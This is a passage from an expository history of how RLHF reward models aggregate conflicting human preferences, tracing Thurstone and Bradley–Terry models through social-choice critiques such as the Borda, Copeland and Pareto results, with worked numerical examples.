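where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve. This is Thurstone's Case V with a different choice of unit. Its random term accounts for inconsistency in one voter's answers, while differences between voters appear in their weights.

A car can't run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged all the voters' weights in advance to make one summary model. They then proved that, for choices generated by such a model, every voting rule in a broad class gives the same winner, apart from ties. The class consists of rules that treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never hurt an option's chances when a voter ranks it higher. It includes the Borda count and several other well-known rules.

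The proof works by swapping options. If A has a higher typical value than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. So no rule in the class can choose B and reject A, which means the car can pick the outcome with the highest average value.

This makes the choice of voting rule seem unimportant, but the averaging has already settled most of the aggregation question before the rule is applied. Suppose three voters give the options A, B and C the values 2, 1, 0; 0, 2, 1; and 1, 0, 2. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but the average value of every option is 1. The summary model is therefore the same as for three voters who are indifferent between all the options.

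Averaging also gives more weight to people who answer consistently. Suppose 70 voters each value A above B by 0.6, and so choose A 73% of the time, while 30 voters value B above A by 2 and choose B 98% of the time. Most voters usually choose A, and A wins 51% of all choices, but the average gap is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.18, so the summary model selects B. This may be fair if consistency is a sign that people care more, but people can also be consistent about trivial preferences.

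Such reversals were uncommon in the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with those of a Borda count over the individual models, and the two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. The summary therefore loses little compared with the individual models, but the test doesn't show that those models describe the voters well. In a simulation with 20 voters and ten features, the researchers needed 30 answers per voter to pick the right winner 84% of the time. The Moral Machine visitors had given about 14 answers each, on questions with 23 features.

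Noothigattu and colleagues still thought of some disagreement as noise. They accepted that visitors might be poorly informed or hasty, and expected much of this "noise" to cancel out when they combined the models. But they also wanted a decision that represented society's preferences, so they had to model the voters separately before combining the models.

Noothigattu and colleagues criticised a parallel project by Rachel Freedman and colleagues for skipping this step. Freedman's group had asked 289 crowdworkers to compare types of kidney patient, fitted a weight to each type, and used the weights to break ties between transplant plans. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the weights are nine to one. Noothigattu's group pointed out that this does not mean helping the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. The same objection applies to a reward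 model's scores when developers treat them as measures of benefit.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the more basic objection that basing a decision on combined opinions does not make it ethical. Even leaving race and ethnicity out of the features is an ethical choice that the designers make before anyone votes.

### Statements that a group can accept

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to a 70-billion-parameter language model. They asked small groups of people in Britain questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. Each person wrote an opinion, the model drafted statements the group might accept, and everyone rated how much they agreed with each statement.

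The reward model received one person's written opinion along with the question and the draft, and predicted that person's agreement. The researchers trained it on pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently. To choose a statement for the group, they combined the predicted scores u₁ to uₙ with a welfare function:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much the rule favours the people who agree least. At 0, W is the average. As α approaches 1, it becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, it becomes the lowest score in the group. For two statements and three people, the results could be:

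| | Predicted scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 6, 6, 1 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Statement Y | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average favours X and the other two rules favour Y, so someone has to decide how much the third person's objection should count. This decision is explicit in the formula but implicit in a single reward model trained on pooled labels.

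In the experiment, however, the choice of rule did not reliably change the average rating or the lowest one. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements chosen by the average already reflected minority views. In 41% of the rounds where people started on different sides, at least one statement won some agreement from everyone. When the researchers secretly withheld one or two people's opinions from the model, those people agreed less with its statements, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

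The rules may also have performed alike because the scores were not comparable between people. Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that they were, but training on pairs does not guarantee this. Adding 5 to both of the third person's scores in the table does not change the prediction that she prefers Y, and X still has the higher average. But the lowest score is now 6 for X and 4 for Y, so the rule that protects the least satisfied person switches from Y to X.

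### Annotators as individuals

Annotation researchers were also moving away from a single true label, as Aroyo and Welty had urged. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another often persisted even with more ratings or more context for the raters. If the disagreements had been random errors around one answer, more ratings should have made that answer clearer.

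In 2021 Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues found that majority voting can under-represent some sociodemographic groups, according to *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In 2022 Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained one network to predict each annotator's labels separately. On subjective tasks, it did at least as well as a network trained on majority labels.

In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, a method that requires developers to choose explicitly whose judgments count. A developer who wants to filter abusive comments first specifies a jury, perhaps with more members from groups that are frequent targets of abuse. Software then predicts how each juror would label a comment and combines the predictions into a verdict. The method does not determine which jury is fair.

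All these projects dealt with labels for text, not rewards for training a chatbot, but they show that by 2022 researchers had practical ways to keep each annotator's labels separate until the final step.

### Why reward model researchers put it off

Researchers may have neglected the aggregation question for at least five reasons, each of which predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
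|---|---|
| They inherited a model that treats disagreement as noise | People who use the model don't see the question |
| They could afford only one label per comparison | People with more money or free labels take it up |
| Their early tasks had known scores | The question appears when the tasks become subjective |
| They framed the problem around one user | Papers describe one person, and several users appear as a later extension |
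| They deliberately deferred it | Papers state the question and leave it to others |

The papers most clearly support two explanations, that researchers deferred the aggregation question and that they focused on a single user. Known scores explain the 2017 work well, but not the work on language models that followed. The inherited model and the cost of labels made the question easier to avoid, but didn't prevent people from asking it.

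In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Lambert, Gilbert and Zick make a version of the inheritance argument. They warn that assumptions from earlier technologies can become blind spots in RLHF, and list among its unstated premises that one model can represent many users' preferences. But they trace the problem largely to control engineering, where a system has a clearly defined goal, rather than to Thurstone or to Bradley and Terry.

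The work of Noothigattu and colleagues is the main evidence against blaming the preference model alone. They used Thurstone's equation and still noticed the aggregation question, as did Bakker and colleagues, who trained their reward model on pairs in the usual way. Both groups fitted the formula to individuals before combining the results. Pooling everyone's labels in a single fit is a separate decision that the formula does not require. The model plausibly contributed, though, because a pooled fit always produces a score, however deeply people disagree, so nothing forces the researcher to ask what the score represents.

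Cost was a constraint, as OpenAI said in the InstructGPT paper. But modelling individuals requires many answers from each person, not several answers to each question. Noothigattu and colleagues modelled individuals with about 14 answers per person because different dilemmas shared the same features. Each InstructGPT contractor must have supplied far more answers than that, and OpenAI knew who had labelled what.

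Bakker and colleagues spent about £46,000 on their study, including payments to more than 3,000 participants, most of whom took part for about an hour. This shows that a large laboratory could afford to investigate the question, but not what a commercial training set would have cost, because the study was small and had a different purpose.

Comparing two projects from 2017 supports the explanation that researchers treated disagreement as error because their tasks had known scores. One group did so while training programs to play Atari games, which have such scores. Another asked whom a self-driving car should kill, a question with no correct answer, and combined people's responses by voting. The comparison is imperfect because the second group included specialists in social choice, who probably chose the problem partly because it needed a vote. Later work on language models fits the explanation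 only in part. Once annotators were judging summaries and chatbot replies, researchers began to write about disagreement and about whose preferences the models learned, but they kept training on pooled labels.

Bakker and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume uniform preferences when summarising articles, because the facts provide an objective standard. OpenAI's summarisation researchers had earlier made that assumption, but they were less sure that their questions had right answers.

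The focus on one user appears throughout the alignment papers of the period. Leike and colleagues wrote about aligning "a single agent to a single user". Fickinger and colleagues observed in 2020 that most work on value alignment involved one human and one AI system, and found this setting appealing because the two share a goal. Even Gabriel, when he compared instructions, intentions and interests as possible targets, dealt mainly with one person and one agent. But with a chatbot, many annotators stood in for "the user", and their labels might conflict even if each annotator had been perfectly clear.

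Leike and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that researchers deferred the question. They left whose preferences to follow and how to combine them outside the scope of their paper "despite their obvious importance", and claimed that, given enough feedback, their approach was agnostic about ethics, users' preferences and the legal or social framework. The passage shows that they had noticed these questions, though their published reason for setting them aside may not have been the real one.

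A good argument for the order they chose is that engineers who can't make a system follow one person's wishes can't make it follow a fair compromise between many people's wishes either. A reward model can also, in principle, learn whatever compromise its trainers choose. Lambert and colleagues conclude from the 2018 passage that the organisation building an application must specify its ethics and explain whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

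The weakness of the argument is that developers can't wait for that specification before they train a model. Anyone who fits a reward model to pooled labels gives each annotator influence in proportion to the number of labels they supply. The 20 or so crowdworkers who produced most of Anthropic's early data therefore had about four times as much influence as all the others combined.

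## Social choice theory reaches preference learning, 2023–2026

By 2022, researchers who trained reward models had acknowledged that their annotators wanted different things, but they had not worked out how fitting one score to everyone's labels treats those differences. In December 2023, two researchers at Berkeley and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved that, under ideal conditions, the fitted score ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule with well-known strengths and defects. Critics could then object to a specific rule rather than to a vague practice of averaging.

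### An unstated premise

Two months earlier, Lambert and colleagues had listed the idea that many users' preferences can be pooled successfully as one of RLHF's unstated premises. They called such premises "presumptions", which practitioners simply adopt, to distinguish them from "assumptions", which an academic field states openly. Economists disagree about whether such pooling is possible, and Lambert and colleagues thought that RLHF treated the question less rigorously than economics does. They wanted developers to disclose more about their data, including whether they treated disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal.

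In the same month, Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem and a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen proved that if a rule gives at least two people some choice that is theirs alone to make, it cannot both follow every unanimous preference and work for every possible set of preferences. Both theorems cover all ways of combining preferences, so they imply that RLHF must fail at least one condition of each theorem, but they don't show which one.

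Other researchers soon took up the subject. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) cite nine independent papers on social choice and RLHF that appeared during the eight months they spent working on theirs.

### Pooled fitting as a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as the annotator's identity, her mood or the instructions she was following. They proved that when hidden context affects the labels, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate against the others, which is the same order as the Borda count.

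When every pair has the same number of labels, sorting options by fitted score gives the same order as sorting them by total wins. If the model predicted too few or too many wins for an option, changing its score would improve the fit, so at the best fit each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. An option with a higher score also has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. Bradley's food researchers had relied on a similar property when they reduced their score cards to totals. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit a 2014 paper with related results, and their own contribution was to apply the mathematics to people with different preferences.

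Suppose 100 people have firm rankings of three replies. Fifty-five rank A first, then B, then C, and the other 45 rank B first, then C, then A. Researchers collect many labels for each pair of replies, with each label coming from a randomly chosen person.

| | Share who prefer it to each rival | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% over B, 55% over C | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% over A, 100% over C | 0.725 | 0.53 |
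| C | 45% over A, 0% over B | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A wins both of its direct contests, but B gets the highest fitted score. The model predicts that 63% of people will choose B over A, when only 45% do. B's unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A, much as Thurstone's scale of crimes placed rape above homicide even though homicide won the direct vote.

B is a reasonable compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second while 45 people rank A last. But Condorcet's method, which Young revived, also treats disagreement as error, and it favours A. It picks the ranking that agrees with the most individual judgments. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 210 of the 300 judgments, and B, A, C agrees with 200. If each judgment is right 60% of the time, the first ranking is about 58 times as probable as the second. The two methods differ because Condorcet assumed that every pair is equally easy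 to judge. The Bradley–Terry model assumes fewer errors between options that are far apart, so the unanimous preference for B over C counts as evidence that B is very good.

Without C, the fit would put A ahead of B by 0.20. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other replies were in the data. In chatbot training, a language model usually writes the replies, so the poor replies it happens to produce can determine which of two good replies scores higher.

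The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a separate score for every option. A real reward model learns from limited labels, usually on replies to the same prompt, and a neural network computes its scores. The Borda count thus describes an idealised form of pooled fitting, and a particular reward model may depart from it.

### Strength of preference and false answers

The fitted score can fail to track how much an option is worth to people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this with simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more was worth double its number to half the people and nothing to the rest, so its average value was still its own number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, under which option 0.7 wins 80% of its comparisons and option 0.9 only 50%,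 although 0.9 is worth more on average.

One example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their labels to mention the grant less often. This spares them a small annoyance but may seriously harm poorer students.

The fit can fail to rank options by their average value even when the majority in every pair prefers the option with the higher average. In the example of 100 people, suppose the 55 each value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the 45 each value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. A has the highest average, 5.5 against 1.45 for B, and a majority prefers it to each of the other options. But the labels are the same as before, so the fit still puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always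 recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

They also identified conditions under which pooled fitting does recover it. Roughly, the hidden differences must vary independently from option to option and follow the same distribution for each. Thurstone's Case V, his simplest equation, makes similar assumptions, so it can rank options by average value when people differ in this way.

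The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If 36 of A's 55 supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls from 0.725 to 0.545, and A comes first with 0.55.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of values for each reply instead of a single number. One version estimates a mean μ and a spread σ, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

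where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve. This is Thurstone's Case III. He took a large spread to mean that an item was ambiguous, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues took it as a warning that something outside the model's input was influencing people's choices. But that something can include one person's own wavering, which they also count as hidden context. A large spread therefore doesn't show that people have lasting differences.

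They tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which crowdworkers had labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. When they trained this version on one half alone, the replies accounted for 89% or 77% of the estimated variation in value, depending on the half. On the combined data, the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected that the labels mixed two standards.

They then used prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply to the safe one 25% of the time. A model that judged each reply by the low end of its estimated range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 points lower. The hidden difference was between two sets of instructions, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the method can find differences in taste.

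### When everyone prefers the lower-scoring reply

Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank one reply above another even when everyone prefers the second, which the Borda count never does. They studied models that score each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features, and tested them against two requirements. Pareto optimality requires the result to rank one option above another if every voter prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. The Bradley–Terry fit can fail both requirements, and so can a broad family of similar methods.

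Suppose the features are detail and politeness. Of the annotators, 70% value the two equally, while 30% dislike detail and don't care about politeness. They compare three replies:

- Reply A has 2 units of detail and 1 of politeness.
- Reply B has 1 unit of each.
- Reply C has none of either.

The majority ranks A first, B second and C third, and the minority ranks them in reverse. The best fit spaces the scores evenly, which requires a weight of about 0.58 on detail and zero on politeness.

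A new reply, D, has 0.01 less detail than C and 0.02 more politeness. Both groups slightly prefer D, but the model scores it below C because the model gives politeness no weight. A and B also need near-identical copies so that adding D doesn't disturb the original fit. Each reply and its copy have almost the same score whatever the weights are, so the unanimous preference between them has almost no influence on the fit.

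The mistake matters even though C and D are so similar, because a reward model also scores replies that nobody has compared. A reply with 1 unit less detail than C and 2 units more politeness would be clearly better than C for everyone, but the model would score it 0.58 lower than C.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the model's weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction is penalized, so disagreement limits how large the weights can grow. The limited weight goes to differences that are common or large in the data, and the model may neglect a subtle difference that everyone cares about. They prove that more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with a single hidden layer, can fail in the same way.

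They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, models using weighted sums regain Pareto optimality if the comparisons are equally long and cover all directions in the feature space evenly. They therefore suggest choosing the training comparisons more carefully.

These proofs rely on examples built to produce the failure, so they don't show how often it happens in large reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity is also rare in a big group. They prefer to think of the voters as a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply could then score higher than another despite being worse on every principle.

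Ge and colleagues would object to the usual method even if these failures were rare. They argue that fitting the most probable scores makes sense if people are making noisy estimates of a common truth, but not if they have legitimate differences in values. When values differ, they would choose a method by the requirements it meets. The method they designed, which counts how many majority contests each option wins and never overrides a unanimous preference, meets both requirements.

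### How annotation differs from an election

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) agreed that researchers had neglected aggregation. They divided preference learning into two problems: generalising from known preferences to new replies, and combining preferences when people disagree. In their view, RLHF research had worked almost exclusively on the first. That focus is reasonable if annotators don't meaningfully disagree.

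But they warned against applying voting theory unchanged, because annotation differs from a standard election in several ways:

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed list of candidates | An unlimited number of possible replies |
| Votes | Each voter can rank every candidate | Each annotator compares a small sample |
| Voters | The people whose preferences count | Annotators who may not represent the users |
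| Result | One or more winners | A score for any reply, including new ones |

Some requirements for voting rules have no clear counterpart in RLHF. One is that an option most voters rank first must win, since a reward model has to score every reply, not just pick a winner. Dai and Fleisig also worried less than Siththaranjan and colleagues about dishonest annotators. They argued that lying is less useful when there are very many options, and cited research on a related problem in which about 10% of participants had to coordinate to change a model's output substantially.

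They tried to adapt other requirements. Their version of Condorcet consistency depends on whether one reply scores higher than another on average across the population. This changes the original idea more than they acknowledge. A Condorcet winner needs a majority against every rival, while an average lets a smaller group with strong preferences outweigh a larger group with weak ones. In the example of 100 people, raising the values of the 45 enough would make B the winner on average without changing anyone's vote.

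Dai and Fleisig didn't think there was one correct rule. They cited the political theorist David Miller, who argued that the Borda count often works well but that some important moral decisions may call for a majority vote. They added that this matters for language models because some preferences, such as how to explain a mathematical problem, can be personalised, while other judgments have to apply to all users.

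### A defence of existing practice

The popularity of chatbots trained with RLHF is puzzling if pooled fitting has these faults. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, proposed that RLHF does better than the critics' examples suggest because developers usually collect only one label per comparison, so every recorded result is 100% to 0%. They proved that the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks a reply first if it wins all its recorded comparisons. If the labels form a complete ranking, the fit reproduces it.

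The theorem is correct, but the "majority" in each contest is a single annotator. Suppose a different person, drawn at random from the earlier 100, judges each of the three pairs. There is a 30% chance that A wins both of its contests and comes first, a 45% chance that B does, and a 25% chance that the labels form a cycle and all three replies tie. A would win a direct vote against either rival, but B is more likely to get the top score. The theorem guarantees that the fit follows the labels, but one label per pair is a poor guide to the majority.

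The theorem also gives each reply its own score. A real reward model is one network trained on many similar prompts, so it still has to reconcile labels from different people, even if no pair is labeled twice.

Xiao and colleagues also proposed that developers who do collect several labels per comparison take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. In the example, A then has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Xiao and colleagues proved that, if every annotator ranks every reply, their method meets four requirements, including Pareto optimality and both of the majority criteria already described. The proof again requires a separate score for each reply. Ge and colleagues had shown that when scores are instead weighted sums of features, no method that uses only majority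 results can guarantee Pareto optimality.

Majority voting removes minority preferences from the data, so the fitted model follows the majority. A 55–45 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label. Developers who want to know what the 45 people think would have to keep their preferences separate, as Bakker and colleagues did. Xiao and colleagues suggested that if 60% of people prefer one reply and 40% prefer another, a chatbot could give each reply in those proportions. They also acknowledged that RLHF does not preserve the preferences of separate groups.

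They also called RLHF's success in meeting the majority criteria "largely incidental" and attributed it to developers being unable to afford more labels.

Neither the usual fit nor the Copeland rule gives a satisfying answer when majority preferences form a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated a population with such preferences over three colours. The RLHF-trained model always output the same arbitrary colour. A model trained to approximate a maximal lottery, which Dudík and colleagues called a von Neumann winner, output each colour about a third of the time.

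### Answers without opinions

All these proposals treat labels as votes. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should first find out whether annotators have preferences to combine. It draws on survey research since the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about. On several political issues, the same people gave nearly unrelated answers months apart.

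The researchers looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. One participant had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of these cases, and in another 14 had made one up on the spot, depending on what came to mind. They attributed only one case to a genuine but unsettled preference.

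These proportions describe cases chosen for their inconsistency, so we can't infer much from them about annotators' answers in general. The researchers also assigned the causes by reading the examples. Still, comparing each person's answers with their own other answers is the right way to look for wavering.

They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When a prompt was reworded without changing its meaning, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version of it.

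The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts as more harmful, with scores averaging 13 points higher than the other half's. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise around a shared opinion, removing it should not shift the average in one direction.

This is strong evidence that the choice of annotators affects the result, but not that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong, because there is no independent answer key for these prompts. Part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale, since someone who rates every dangerous request close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore risks removing people with more permissive views, even if they hold those views sincerely. Ghafouri and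 colleagues say nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves reward models.

Annotators can also be consistent while answering different questions. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass a test of whether they give the same answers when asked again.

Chua and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion from a small study in Malaysia, where 20 participants judged replies to 107 prompts on local topics. Three people saw each prompt and could accept any number of its three replies. On 79% of prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more people. Chua and colleagues inferred that choosing a single winner would often discard replies that were valid from another cultural or historical viewpoint. For example, 1957 and 1963 are both defensible dates for Malaysia's independence, because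 Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the replies they saw. If they had accepted each reply at random with that probability, two or more replies would have won majority support on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had real grounds for accepting different replies. Participants judged each reply only once, so the study didn't measure how stable their views were.

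### Current practice

Teaching material now covers both the old method and the criticism of it. Lambert's 2026 textbook on RLHF teaches the Bradley–Terry penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents Ge and colleagues' theorem and describes the standard fit as one of the methods that fail the theorem's two requirements.

Most of the evidence about how companies treat conflicting labels is second-hand. Ghafouri and colleagues write that reward models learn to predict the majority label, and that developers filter out items with high disagreement or give them less weight. Chua and colleagues write that standard training often treats disagreement as random variation. Both papers criticise these practices, but neither describes a particular company's internal procedures. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues had already complained that developers did not always document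 or share how they collected and adjusted their data.

The descriptions also don't fully agree on how many labels developers collect per comparison. Xiao and colleagues say developers usually collect one, citing OpenAI's account of GPT-4, but note that other researchers assume companies combine several. Developers can see direct conflicts between annotators, and have to decide what to do about them, only if they collect several labels per pair. If they collect one, the reward model averages over people's differences without anyone having decided that those differences are errors.
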